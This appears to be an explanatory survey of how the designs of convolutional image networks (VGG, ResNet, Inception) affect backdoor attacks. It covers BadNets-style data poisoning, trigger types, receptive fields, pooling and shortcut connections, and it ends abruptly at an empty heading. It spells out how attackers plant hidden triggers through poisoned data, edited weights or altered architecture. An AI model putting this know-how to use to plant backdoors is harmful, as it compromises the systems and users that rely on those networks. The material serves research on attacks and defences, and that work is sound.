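# VGG, ResNet and Inception: how convolutional network design affects backdoors

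## Convolutional networks and backdoors: what the comparison needs

VGG, ResNet and Inception are three families of neural network for recognising images, published in 2014 and 2015 by research groups at Oxford, Microsoft and Google. VGG stacks many layers of small filters, ResNet adds connections that skip over layers, and Inception runs filters of several sizes side by side. A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a trained network that produces an output chosen by an attacker when a particular pattern, called the trigger, appears in an image. The network works normally on other images. For example, a street-sign classifier with a backdoor might recognise ordinary stop signs reliably but label any stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed limit sign.

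Security researchers use all three families as test networks, and their experiments give conflicting results about which is the most vulnerable. To make sense of these results, readers need to know how such networks process an image, how an attacker plants a backdoor, and what the published percentages measure.

### From pixels to a label

A colour image is three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter or kernel, across its input. At each position it multiplies every weight by the input number beneath it and adds up the products, as Dumoulin and Visin (2016) explain in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*. The sums form a new grid, called a channel or feature map. A layer has many filters, and each produces its own channel. In deeper layers a filter spans all the channels of the layer before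 it, so it can respond to combinations of simpler patterns. The weights stay the same at every position, so a filter that responds to a white square in one corner responds to the same square anywhere else. After each convolution, the network applies a simple function, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

The stride is the number of pixels the filter moves at each step, and padding is a border of zeros around the input. For an input of width i, a filter of width k, padding p and stride s, the output has width (i + 2p − k)/s + 1, with the fraction rounded down. A 3×3 filter with stride 2 on a 5×5 input with a one-pixel border therefore gives a 3×3 output. Pooling layers also slide a window across each channel, but they output only the largest or the average value in the window. Pooling makes the network less sensitive to small shifts of the image. The type of pooling matters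 for small triggers because taking the maximum preserves an isolated strong response, while averaging dilutes it.

Many networks also contain batch normalisation, which *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) introduced to speed up training. During training, the layer subtracts each channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation, both computed over all positions in the current small batch of images. It then multiplies the result by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. After training, the layer uses fixed statistics from the training data instead, so it amounts to one multiplication and one addition per channel. If a single channel responds to a trigger, one learned number can therefore strengthen or silence that channel.

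The last stage is the classifier. The network flattens or averages its final channels into a list of numbers and passes them through one or more fully connected layers, in which every input feeds every output, to produce one score per class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and the network predicts the class with the highest probability.

### How much of the image one unit covers

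The receptive field of a unit is the region of the input image that can influence it. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its size for a network with a single path from input to output. The field starts at one pixel, and each convolutional or pooling layer with a kernel or window of size k enlarges it by (k − 1) × S, where S is the product of the strides of all earlier layers.

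One example is the small digit classifier in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the paper that introduced the best-known backdoor attack. The classifier takes 28×28-pixel images as input.

| Layer | Kernel | Stride | Product of earlier strides | Output map | Receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 5×5 | 1 | 1 | 24×24 | 5 |
| Pooling 1 | 2×2 | 2 | 1 | 12×12 | 6 |
| Convolution 2 | 5×5 | 1 | 2 | 8×8 | 14 |
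| Pooling 2 | 2×2 | 2 | 2 | 4×4 | 16 |

Each position in the final 4×4 map covers a 16×16 region. Only one of the sixteen positions covers a pixel in the extreme bottom-right corner, so any sign of a trigger there has to reach the classifier through that position.

The large networks have far wider receptive fields. Araujo and colleagues calculate widths of 212 pixels for VGG-16, 483 for ResNet-50 and 1,311 for Inception-v3, using the longest-reaching path where a network has several. Typical inputs are 224 or 299 pixels wide, and many backdoor experiments use images only 32 pixels wide. The formula alone will therefore rarely explain why one family detects a trigger that another misses. It also overstates a unit's reach, because pixels near the centre of the field influence the unit by more routes than pixels at the edge. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016) found in *Understanding the Effective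 Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that the effective field has a bell-shaped profile and fills only a fraction of the theoretical one.

### Planting a backdoor through the training data

The usual way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training set. In Gu and colleagues' procedure, the attacker copies randomly chosen training images, stamps the trigger on the copies, gives each copy the label the attacker wants and adds the copies to the training set. The network is then trained as usual. Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on all the labels, including the false ones, and relying on a pattern that always appears with the same label is an easy way to do that. The experimenter then tests the network on untouched test images and on test images with the trigger.

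On handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel as the trigger, the poisoned networks' error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without a backdoor. They gave the attacker's label on at least 99.91% of triggered images. A user who tested the network only on clean images would not notice the backdoor. The same procedure worked on American traffic signs, where a yellow square caused the network to classify 90.3% of stop signs as speed limits. The backdoor also worked on a photograph of a real stop sign with a Post-it note on it.

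Three numbers describe such an experiment. The poisoning rate is the share of training images that carry the trigger. Clean accuracy is accuracy on test images without the trigger. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that the network assigns to the attacker's target class. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, has ten classes, 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the attacker stamps the trigger on 2,500 training images and relabels them. If the trained network classifies 9,200 of the 10,000 clean test images correctly, its clean accuracy is 92%. The experimenter then stamps the trigger on the 9,000 test images that do not already belong to the target class. If the network assigns 8,550 of them to the target class, the ASR is 95%.

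Papers measure ASR and poisoning rate in different ways, which can affect comparisons between their results. If the triggered test set includes the target class's own images, a CIFAR-10 network with no backdoor will have an ASR of nearly 10%, because it classifies those images correctly. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) used a stricter test, counting a prediction only if the network gave it a probability above 0.85. *SoK* (Abad, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023), a systematic comparison of triggers, adds poisoned images to the training set and divides their number by the set's original size to get the poisoning rate. Other experimenters replace clean images instead. At 5% the two conventions nearly agree, but at 50% the added images make up only a third of the enlarged set.

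### Four attacks that recur

BadNets, named after the paper by Gu and colleagues, stamps a small patch on the image, such as a 3×3 white square in the lower right corner. Blended, from Chen and colleagues, lays a faint pattern over the whole image. Each pixel becomes α times the pattern plus (1 − α) times the original, with a small α to keep the overlay hard to notice. Chen and colleagues needed only 115 such images, in a training set of about 600,000 faces, to reach an ASR above 80%. Both triggers are static, meaning they are the same on every image.

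*Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced SSBA, in which a separate encoder network hides a short string of text in each image as invisible noise. The noise is different for each image. WaNet (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) bends the image slightly along a smooth warping field. The field is fixed, but its effect on the pixels depends on the image, so *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large benchmark of attacks and defences, also classes WaNet as sample-specific.

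WaNet also assumes a stronger attacker, one who controls the training itself, whereas BadNets, Blended and SSBA need only access to the training data. In WaNet's standard set-up, about 10% of the images carry the trigger warp and the target label, and another 20% carry randomly altered warps with correct labels. Nguyen and Tran found that without those extra images, the networks learned pixel-level artefacts of the warping and a common detector caught them. Comparing BadNets with WaNet on the same network therefore changes both the trigger and the attacker's powers.

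### Where a backdoor can sit

Poisoning puts a backdoor in a network's weights through training. An attacker who has a trained network can also put one there directly by altering its parameters, as Hong and colleagues (2021) do in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. Alternatively, the attacker can leave the weights alone and change the architecture, that is, the network's layers and connections. Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025) survey backdoors of this kind in *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*.

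Wired-in backdoors can survive retraining from scratch, unlike the other kinds. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) planted poisoned, hand-edited and wired-in backdoors in copies of VGG-11, a small VGG network. They then reset every weight and retrained the copies on a different dataset, one of faces. The poisoned and hand-edited backdoors disappeared. The wired-in backdoor still reduced accuracy to chance whenever the trigger appeared, but it could not force the network to give a chosen answer.

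Deliberately malicious wiring is separate from the ordinary differences between VGG, ResNet and Inception. Childress and colleagues describe skip connections like ResNet's as perfectly benign in themselves, and as a security concern only when an attacker uses the extra routes to hide something. A design with no malicious intent could still make poisoning easier or harder, and most published comparisons test whether it does.

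### What design could change

Gu and colleagues point out that an attacker would ideally add a separate trigger detector to the victim's network. But the user normally chooses the architecture in advance, so the attacker has to build the detector into the existing layers by finding suitable weights. What those layers can do therefore matters at every stage from the input pixels to the output.

For a backdoor to work, some filter must respond to the trigger. If large strides or pooling blur a small patch or faint noise before any filter has responded to it, later layers cannot detect it. The layers must then carry the signal to the end of the network. Each can mix it with features of the real object or average it away, though skip connections may let the signal bypass some layers. Finally, the classifier must link the signal to the target label strongly enough to outweigh the evidence for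 the true class. A classifier that retains positional information can use the location of a patch that always appears in one corner, but one that averages each channel over all positions cannot do so directly.

The original experiments show signs of these stages. In the digit network, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters that appeared to be dedicated to the trigger. They found none in the traffic-sign network, where signs and stickers appear at many sizes and angles, and they suggest that its layers build up a detector gradually. In that network's last convolutional layer, though, three groups of neurons became active only when the trigger was present. The researchers multiplied the input weights of these neurons by 20 and retrained the final layers on Swedish signs. Accuracy on triggered images was 45.1%, compared with 61.6% without the multiplication, so the neurons evidently carried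 the trigger's signal. Accuracy on clean images also fell, from 74.9% to 68.3%. Because each task used a single architecture, these results don't show whether another design would have behaved differently.

Researchers still usually study this question on the older networks. Wu and colleagues ran their 2024 benchmark on a ResNet, a VGG and two newer designs, at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) uses ResNet-18 and VGG-19, and *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) uses ResNet18, ResNet50 and VGG16. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) measures how visible a trace each attack leaves inside a network. When eight attacks were ranked by their trace in the internal features, the rankings on ResNet18 and VGG16 had a correlation of 0.85, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The order is broadly similar on both networks, though individual attacks may change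 places. None of these four works includes an Inception network. Abad and colleagues tested one, GoogLeNet, but the evidence on that family is thinner and generally older.

A network may also differ from the original design it is named after. The VGG19-BN in *BackdoorBench* has batch normalisation, which was introduced after VGG. *What Response Marginals Miss* (2026) trains a ResNet-18 on 32×32 images with a 4×4 patch in the corner as the trigger, but replaces the first convolution with a 3×3 filter of stride 1 and removes the pooling layer after it. The standard ResNet-18 begins with a 7×7 convolution and a pooling layer, both of stride 2. These would shrink a 32×32 image to an 8×8 map before the first block, so the patch would cover about one position. In the modified network, the map is still 32×32 at that point and the patch covers 4×4 positions.

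## VGG: stacked small filters and a large fully connected classifier

VGG is named after the Visual Geometry Group at Oxford. In *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) tested how much depth alone improves a network by adding convolutional layers while keeping the rest of the design fixed. Their networks ranged from 11 to 19 layers with weights. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the network's top prediction was wrong for 29.6% of images with 11 layers, 27.0% with 16 and 27.3% with 19, so going beyond 16 layers did not reduce the error further. VGG-16 and VGG-19, named for their layer counts, are the versions used most often in backdoor research.

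Each VGG layer takes its input only from the layer before it, and a very large fully connected classifier at the end turns the result into a class. A trigger's signal has to persist through every layer, and the type of classifier affects how much the trigger's position in the image matters.

### Why the filters are small

Earlier networks began with wide filters, such as 11×11 with stride 4 or 7×7 with stride 2. VGG uses 3×3 filters, the smallest that have a centre and a neighbour on every side, with stride 1 throughout. A stack of layers with small filters can cover the same area of the image as one large filter. Each first-layer output depends on 3×3 pixels, and each second-layer output depends on a 3×3 block of first-layer outputs, which covers 5×5 pixels. A third layer extends this to 7×7.

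The stack of three 3×3 layers also has fewer weights than a single 7×7 layer. Suppose every layer takes in C channels and produces C channels. Each 3×3 filter spans all C input channels, so it has 9C weights, and a layer of C filters has 9C². Three such layers have 27C² weights, while a single 7×7 layer has 49C², or 81% more. With 256 channels, the stack has 1.8 million weights and the 7×7 layer has 3.2 million.

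The stack also replaces negative numbers with zero three times instead of once, which lets it respond to patterns that no single filter can pick out. Without these steps, the three convolutions would amount to a single 7×7 filter. Simonyan and Zisserman tested whether stacking helps by replacing each pair of 3×3 layers in their 13-layer network with one 5×5 layer. The shallower network's error was 7% higher.

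For a small trigger, the stride matters at least as much as the filter size. VGG's first layer has a stride of 1, so it applies its filters at every pixel and processes a patch of a few pixels before any pooling can blur it.

The patch's shape matters too. Koffas (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks in Neural Networks*, a master's thesis from Delft, compared two 64-pixel triggers on a small VGG-like network for CIFAR-10. Averaged over different training lengths and numbers of poisoned images, a 2×32 line across the middle of the image had an ASR of 76%, and an 8×8 square in the middle had 61%. Koffas's explanation is that a long, thin shape overlaps more positions of a first-layer 3×3 filter (128 for the line and 100 for the square, allowing for the edge of the image). This can't fully explain the results, since the same square did slightly better in a corner (64%), where it overlaps only 81 positions.

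### VGG-16 layer by layer

VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers in five blocks and three fully connected layers. Each block ends with a max-pooling layer that halves the width and height of the map. The parameter counts below include one bias, a learned constant, for each filter or unit.

| Part | Layers | Output | Parameters | Receptive field at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 2 convolutions, 64 channels; pooling | 112×112×64 | 38,720 | 6 |
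| Block 2 | 2 convolutions, 128 channels; pooling | 56×56×128 | 221,440 | 16 |
| Block 3 | 3 convolutions, 256 channels; pooling | 28×28×256 | 1,475,328 | 44 |
| Block 4 | 3 convolutions, 512 channels; pooling | 14×14×512 | 5,899,776 | 100 |
| Block 5 | 3 convolutions, 512 channels; pooling | 7×7×512 | 7,079,424 | 212 |
| Fully connected 1 | 4,096 units | 4,096 | 102,764,544 | whole image |
| Fully connected 2 | 4,096 units | 4,096 | 16,781,312 | whole image |
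| Fully connected 3 | 1,000 units | 1,000 | 4,097,000 | whole image |

VGG-16 has about 138 million parameters, and almost three quarters of them are in the first fully connected layer. The last convolutional block produces 512 channels of 7×7 values, or 25,088 numbers. The network flattens these into a list, and each of the layer's 4,096 units has its own weight for every number on the list. That takes 25,088 × 4,096 weights, or about 103 million. The 13 convolutional layers together have fewer than 15 million.

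### Following a patch through the layers

In VGG, the second convolutional layer is the first whose units can respond to a whole 5×5 trigger patch. The receptive field is 3 pixels wide after the first convolution and 5 after the second. Both layers have stride 1, so a unit is centred on every pixel, and wherever the patch lies, exactly one second-layer unit has a field that coincides with it.

A 10×10 patch first fits inside a single unit's receptive field at the third or fourth convolution, depending on where the patch is placed. The first pooling layer widens the field to 6 pixels and leaves neighbouring units two pixels apart. The third convolution adds 2 × 2 = 4 pixels, which gives a field of exactly 10. Because these fields start only at every second pixel, the patch fits inside one only if its top and left edges both line up with that grid, as they do in one placement out of four. The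 other placements first fit at the fourth convolution, which has a field of 14 pixels. A 10×10 patch flush with the bottom-right corner of a 224-pixel image lines up with the grid, so it fits at the third.

After the second convolution detects a trigger in a 5×5 patch, the signal still has to pass through eleven more convolutions and five pooling layers, because VGG has no connections that skip layers. If no filter in some layer responds to the channels that carry the signal, the signal is lost. In principle, a filter can copy the trigger's channel unchanged with a weight of one at its centre for that channel and zeros elsewhere, and max pooling keeps an isolated strong response. But training has to find such weights, or a mixture that works as well, in every layer, while the same layers also learn to recognise ordinary objects.

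The corrections that create a trigger detector travel the same chain in reverse, so an error at the output can adjust an early filter only through all the later layers. Long chains can make this difficult. Simonyan and Zisserman found that bad starting weights could stall the training of deep networks, so they started their deeper versions with layers from the trained 11-layer one. They later found that better random starting weights made this unnecessary. In a ResNet, shortcut connections give both the signal and the corrections a second route.

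### Flattening and averaging

VGG's flattened list keeps the position of every value. Write F(k, p) for the value of channel k at position p of the last map. A unit that reads the flattened map computes

sum over all k and p of w(k, p) × F(k, p),

with a separate weight w(k, p) for each channel at each position. In VGG-16 there are 49 positions, and each has about 2.1 million weights of its own in the first fully connected layer. Training can therefore link a trigger's channel to the target class at the bottom right of the map and leave the link at zero everywhere else.

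ResNet and GoogLeNet, the first Inception network, use global average pooling, which replaces each channel by its average over all positions. For GoogLeNet, *Deep Learning for Visual Recognition* (2016) describes this as a way to eliminate a large number of parameters. With N positions, a unit that reads the averages computes

sum over all k of v(k) × (average of F(k, p) over the N positions).

This is the flattened version with the restriction that w(k, p) equals v(k)/N at every position, so the unit can't treat a response in the corner differently from the same response in the centre. Averaging also dilutes local responses. If a trigger produces a value of 10 at one position of a 7×7 map and zero at the other 48, the average is about 0.2, and the classifier needs a large weight to compensate.

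Even so, a patch's position can affect the average, because a patch near the edge influences fewer units. Based on receptive-field calculations, a 5×5 patch in the bottom-right corner can influence 9 of the 49 positions in VGG-16's last map, while one in the centre can influence all 49.

To classify images larger than 224×224 pixels, Simonyan and Zisserman treated VGG's first fully connected layer as a 7×7 convolution, slid it across the larger feature map and averaged the resulting class scores. The weights still differed by position within each 7×7 window.

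Experiments on images give little support to the idea that a trigger learned in one corner works anywhere in the image on ResNet or GoogLeNet, as it would if only the last layers mattered. Under the same assumption, the trigger would work only in that corner on VGG.

### Moving the trigger after training

Koffas tested it directly by building two versions of each of three CIFAR-10 networks, one with flattening and one with global average pooling. Two of the networks were small and VGG-like, with six and four convolutional layers. The third, which the thesis calls ResNet18, ends in an 8×8 map with only 64 channels, while the standard ResNet-18 ends with 512. Koffas poisoned 100 of the 50,000 training images with a randomly coloured 8×8 square in one position, trained the networks for 50 epochs (passes through the training set), and then placed the square elsewhere on the test images. Each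 result is the average of three runs.

In most cases the trigger worked only in the position used for training, with either kind of final layer. The exception was a move from a corner to the middle:

| Network | Last feature map | Corner used in training | ASR in the middle, flattening | ASR in the middle, average pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six convolutions | 4×4×128 | upper left | 0.34% | 46% |
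| | | lower right | 0.77% | 48% |
| Four convolutions | 8×8×128 | upper left | 0.7% | 59% |
| | | lower right | 1.21% | 27% |
| Small "ResNet18" | 8×8×64 | upper left | 3% | 25% |
| | | lower right | 9% | 37% |

Pooling clearly had an effect, but it did not produce a trigger that works everywhere. In the six-convolution network, a square in a corner can influence 9 of the 16 final positions, while one in the middle can influence all 16. This may explain why only the move from a corner to the middle succeeded. A trigger learned from the weaker average in a corner could still be strong enough in the middle, while the opposite move would weaken it. Koffas did not test this explanation.

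The "ResNet18" rows are weaker evidence than the others. That network's clean accuracy was about 13 percentage points lower without pooling, so the two versions differed in much more than how they treat position.

Koffas, Picek and Conti (2022), in *Dynamic Backdoors with Global Average Pooling*, repeated the test on the six-convolution network with ten runs per setting. They again poisoned 100 images, but stopped training once performance on held-out images no longer improved. The ASR was at least 90% when the square stayed where it had been in training. When the square moved, pooling raised the ASR in only three cases, and only to 33%. Much higher poisoning rates made no notable difference. Both versions were about equally accurate on clean images, and pooling removed only 6% of the parameters, so this comparison best isolates the effect of the final layer.

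The same change had the predicted effect in speech recognition, where the trigger was a short tone. In the larger of two sound networks, pooling made the tone work at the beginning, middle or end of a recording, regardless of its position during training. Without pooling, it worked only in its training position. In the smaller network, pooling also removed 92% of the parameters, and the attack then failed on the full set of 30 spoken words even when the tone stayed in its training position.

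### How position survives averaging

Koffas and colleagues suggest that pooling achieves little in deep image networks because the convolutions have already discarded spatial information. But the trigger did not work in every position, as it would have, with or without pooling, if that information were gone.

Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) offer a better account in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*. They placed a small CIFAR-10 photograph in one cell of a black grid and trained a ResNet-18 ending in global average pooling to identify the cell. The network was 100% accurate on grids of 3×3, 5×5 and 7×7 cells. In a second version, they randomly shuffled the averaged channels before the classifier, and accuracy fell to 79%, 38% and 21% respectively. The network had evidently learned to use different channels for different locations, and averaging a channel over the map preserves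 the information about which channel was active.

For example, in a VGG with 32×32 inputs, the last block works on maps of only 2×2 positions, surrounded by a border of zeros. A 3×3 filter whose only non-zero weight is in its lower-right corner picks up the lower-right value when centred on the upper-left position. When it is centred on any of the other three positions, that weight falls on the border and the output is zero. The resulting channel responds only to features in the lower right of the image, even after average or max pooling.

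The location task shows only that a network can encode position when trained to do so. Ordinary classifiers are also sensitive to position. Islam and colleagues shifted test images by up to 8 pixels and found that a normally trained ResNet-18 still predicted the same class for 90.8% of images on CIFAR-10, but for only 70.1% on CIFAR-100. Poisoning may make a network rely on location even more, because a static trigger always appears in the same place and training does not penalise a detector that works only there.

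Location can also affect how well a network learns a trigger that never moves. In Koffas's VGG-like networks, no position was consistently best for square triggers. The middle was worst for an 8×8 square and best for a 17×17 one. In the small ResNet, the middle was always slightly better. Abad and colleagues likewise found that no position was best across their experiments, and concluded that convolutional networks sometimes use a trigger's absolute location.

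### What "VGG" means in CIFAR-10 studies

Most experiments that compare VGG with ResNet use small images, which can remove the difference between their classifiers. VGG's five pooling layers reduce a 32×32 image to 16×16, 8×8, 4×4, 2×2 and finally 1×1. The last map has 512 channels, so flattening it and averaging it give the same 512 numbers. The first fully connected layer then has weights for one position instead of 49.

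Researchers usually shrink the classifier as well. A common CIFAR-10 version of VGG-16 drops both 4,096-unit layers and connects the 512 numbers directly to the ten classes. This classifier has 5,130 parameters, compared with nearly 124 million in the original. The whole network then has about 14.7 million parameters, little more than a tenth of the original. Findings about this version are not evidence about the effect of a large classifier.

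Many versions also add batch normalisation, which the original did not have. Simonyan and Zisserman tried an older kind of normalisation, but it did not reduce errors, so they left it out of their deeper networks. Batch normalisation adds only 8,448 learned parameters to VGG-16, two for each channel, but some pruning defences depend on them.

In *BackdoorBench*, Wu and colleagues use a VGG19-BN, a name that indicates batch normalisation but not the size of the classifier. Their images are 32×32 for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, and 64×64 for CIFAR-100 and the 200-class Tiny ImageNet. If the network keeps VGG-19's five pooling layers, its final feature map has one position for a CIFAR-10 image and four for a 64×64 image, and even a full-size classifier could not recover the positions removed by pooling.

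### The same patch on VGG-19 and ResNet

Triggers depend on position to a similar degree in both families, as expected when their classifiers differ so little. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, trained VGG-19 and ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 with a 3×3 black and grey square in the bottom-right corner. Moving the square by two or three pixels on the test images cut the ASR from 100% to below 50%.

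They also flipped whole test images horizontally, which moves the square to the opposite corner. The ASR dropped from 100% to 1.1% on VGG-19 and to 0.8% on ResNet-34, while clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on both. Shrinking the images slightly and padding them back to size lowered the ASR to 1.6% and 1.5%. These transformations change the square's appearance as well as its position, so they are a less precise test than moving the square alone, but the results are nearly identical for the two designs.

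Wu and colleagues moved the BadNets patch between the middle and the four corners of the image on PreAct-ResNet18, a ResNet variant with reordered layers, and on VGG19-BN. On CIFAR-10, a backdoor trained with the patch in the top-left corner also responded to a patch in the top-right corner, but not to one in either bottom corner. This pattern did not appear on CIFAR-100. At higher poisoning rates, triggers generally still worked after larger changes. The further the test patch was from the training position, the smaller the share of neurons it activated.

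Random mirroring of the training images is a likely cause of the left-right pattern. It is a standard way to add variety to training data, and Simonyan and Zisserman used it for the original VGG. If the software mirrors images after the attacker has stamped them, some top-left patches move to the top-right corner and the network learns both positions, but no patch moves from top to bottom. The absence of the pattern on CIFAR-100 would make sense if those networks were trained without mirroring, although Wu and colleagues do not discuss this possibility.

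Koffas, by contrast, switched off the random shifts and rotations normally used with the six-convolution network because they distorted the trigger. The square therefore appeared in only one place during training, which may partly explain why the trigger worked almost nowhere else. Li and colleagues deliberately applied random transformations to their poisoned images before training, and the resulting backdoors still worked when a defender flipped or shrank the test images.

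## ResNet: do shortcut connections carry the trigger?

A ResNet, short for residual network, has shortcut connections that carry a block's input around the block's layers and add it to their output. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced the design in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* and trained versions with 18 to 152 layers on ImageNet. The classifiers of VGG and ResNet barely differ on small images, so the shortcuts are the most obvious remaining difference. They let a trigger's signal bypass most of the layers, which it cannot do in VGG. Several security papers therefore propose that shortcuts help a backdoor, but experiments that weaken the shortcuts give the idea only limited support.

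### Why extra layers made networks worse

He and colleagues found that a plain 56-layer network had a higher error on CIFAR-10 than a plain 20-layer one, on both the training and test images. They called this the degradation problem. Overfitting, in which a network memorises its training images and does badly on new ones, can't explain it, because overfitting would lower the training error.

In principle, a deeper network should never do worse than a shallower one on the training data, because adding layers that pass their input on unchanged to a trained shallow network would leave its error the same. But training failed to find this solution or one as good.

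ResNet makes it easy for a layer to change nothing. Suppose that a small group of layers ought to turn its input x into H(x). In a ResNet the layers learn only the difference, F(x) = H(x) − x, and the shortcut adds the input back:

y = F(x) + x

If a block should leave its input unchanged, training only has to push the weights in F towards zero. To do the same, a plain network would need filters that copy every channel exactly. He and colleagues also measured the strength of the layers' outputs on CIFAR-10. They were generally weaker in ResNets than in plain networks, and weaker still in deeper ResNets, so each block changes its input only modestly.

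To test whether the shortcuts caused the improvement, the researchers built plain control networks with the same layers, widths and number of parameters but no shortcuts. The table gives the top-1 error on ImageNet.

| Layers | Plain network | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

ResNet's shortcuts cut the error by 3.5 percentage points at 34 layers. At 18 layers they sped up early training but hardly changed the final result. On CIFAR-10, a plain network with 110 layers had an error above 60%, while ResNets of that depth averaged 6.61%. Backdoor researchers mostly use ResNet-18, which is shallow enough to learn its ordinary task without shortcuts.

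### Inside ResNet-18

Each block in ResNet-18 has two 3×3 convolutions, each followed by batch normalisation. The block replaces negative numbers with zero after the first convolution, and again after adding the shortcut. The network consists of one convolution and a pooling layer, eight blocks, global average pooling and a fully connected layer. The blocks form four stages of two, with 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels.

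Five of the eight shortcuts copy their input exactly. The other three are in the first blocks of the second, third and fourth stages, which halve the width and height of the feature map and double the number of channels. Because the input and output of these blocks differ in shape, the shortcut usually contains a 1×1 convolution with stride 2, known as a projection. It mixes the channels using learned weights and reads only one position in every four.

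No shortcut bypasses the first convolution, so shortcuts never carry a trigger's raw pixels. The most direct path through ResNet-18 consists of the first convolution, three projections and the classifier. This path is itself a small network with four learned convolutions.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, moved batch normalisation and the zeroing step in front of each convolution, so nothing alters the sum after the addition. The change reduced the CIFAR-10 error of a 164-layer ResNet from 5.93% to 5.46%. The PreAct-ResNet18 in *BackdoorBench* uses this order.

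### How shortcuts affect training

With the reordered blocks, each block's output is its input plus a correction. Let xₘ be the input to block m and xₙ the input to some later block n. Adding up the corrections gives

xₙ = xₘ + S, where S is the sum of F(xᵢ) for all blocks i from m to n − 1.

The later block therefore receives the earlier value plus everything the blocks in between have added. In a plain network, each layer instead multiplies the signal by a new set of weights.

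Training works backwards from the error, E, by calculating its gradient, which describes how E would change if each number in the network changed slightly. For the earlier block, the gradient is

∂E/∂xₘ = ∂E/∂xₙ × (1 + ∂S/∂xₘ).

The 1 in the formula comes from the shortcuts, which carry the later block's gradient back to the earlier block undiminished, in addition to whatever passes back through the layers. The two terms could cancel only if ∂S/∂xₘ were −1, which is unlikely to hold for every image in a batch. The formula is exact only where the shortcuts pass their input on unchanged. It is not exact for projection shortcuts, or for the original ResNet design, which applies a ReLU after each addition.

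In their 2016 paper, He and colleagues also tested weakening every shortcut by a constant factor. The 1 in the formula then becomes the product of these factors. In a 110-layer ResNet with 54 blocks, halving each shortcut multiplies the direct term by 0.5⁵⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷. That network failed to train properly, with an error above 20%, and so did a version with no shortcuts. In ResNet-18, the same halving leaves 1/256 of the direct term, and an 18-layer network can train even without the direct term.

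### Eight paths through three blocks

Another way to understand a ResNet is to list the routes through it. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, wrote out the output of three blocks, with y₀ as the input and f₁, f₂ and f₃ as the layers of each block:

y₃ = y₂ + f₃(y₂)
= [y₁ + f₂(y₁)] + f₃(y₁ + f₂(y₁))

Replacing y₁ with y₀ + f₁(y₀) leaves only the original input and the three sets of layers. At each block the signal can go through the layers or around them, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths:

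| Blocks whose layers the path uses | Number of paths |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| One | 3 |
| Two | 3 |
| All three | 1 |

ResNet-18 has 2⁸ = 256 paths by this count, and VGG has one. The paths are not independent networks, because they share layers and the layers are non-linear. Applying f₃ to a sum is not the same as applying it to each part and adding the results.

Veit and colleagues tested how much the paths depend on one another by deleting layers from trained networks and testing the networks on CIFAR-10 without retraining. Their VGG had 15 layers with 128 channels each, so that the remaining layers would still fit together after a deletion. Deleting any one layer reduced the VGG's accuracy to chance. In a 110-layer ResNet, they deleted the layers of one block and kept its shortcut. This made no noticeable difference for most blocks and had a modest effect for the blocks that shrink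 the feature map. With ten of the 54 blocks deleted, only one path in 1,024 remained, but the error was still around 20%.

The shorter paths also carried almost all of the gradient during training. These paths pass through 5 to 17 blocks and make up 0.45% of all paths. When the researchers trained only 23 randomly chosen blocks on each batch, so that training used only paths of about this length, the network's error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for normal training.

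Veit and colleagues conclude that a ResNet behaves like a collection of shallow networks. *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (2016) proposes that an early block makes a rough estimate of the features and the following blocks refine it. Deleting one block therefore only makes the estimate a little rougher. In both accounts, the shortcuts keep the results of early layers available to later ones. But the deletion tests used only clean images, and they removed layers rather than shortcuts.

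### How a shortcut could preserve a trigger

Suppose an early block of a ResNet responds to a small patch by raising the value of one channel. The shortcuts carry that increase forward in the running sum unless a later block subtracts it or a projection fails to pass it on. *BadRes* (2022), which presents an attack on residual connections, gives this as the reason for targeting them. *TrojanZoo* (2020), a benchmark of attacks and defences, found ResNet more vulnerable than VGG and offers a similar explanation.

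The same mechanism also preserves the features of ordinary objects, so shortcuts favour the backdoor only if the trigger depends more on features from the early layers than the objects do. That is plausible for a black and white patch, which a filter in the first layer or two can detect, whereas recognising a cat takes many layers. It is less obvious for WaNet's warping, which has no fixed pattern of pixels.

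Projections also limit how much a shortcut can preserve. In a ResNet-18 adapted for 32×32 images, the first convolution spreads the response to a 3×3 patch over up to 5×5 positions, and the layers in the first stage spread it further. The first projection samples some of these positions, so the signal can get through. But training must still find weights that carry it across each of the three projections or through the layers beside them.

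### Shortcut connections and shortcut features

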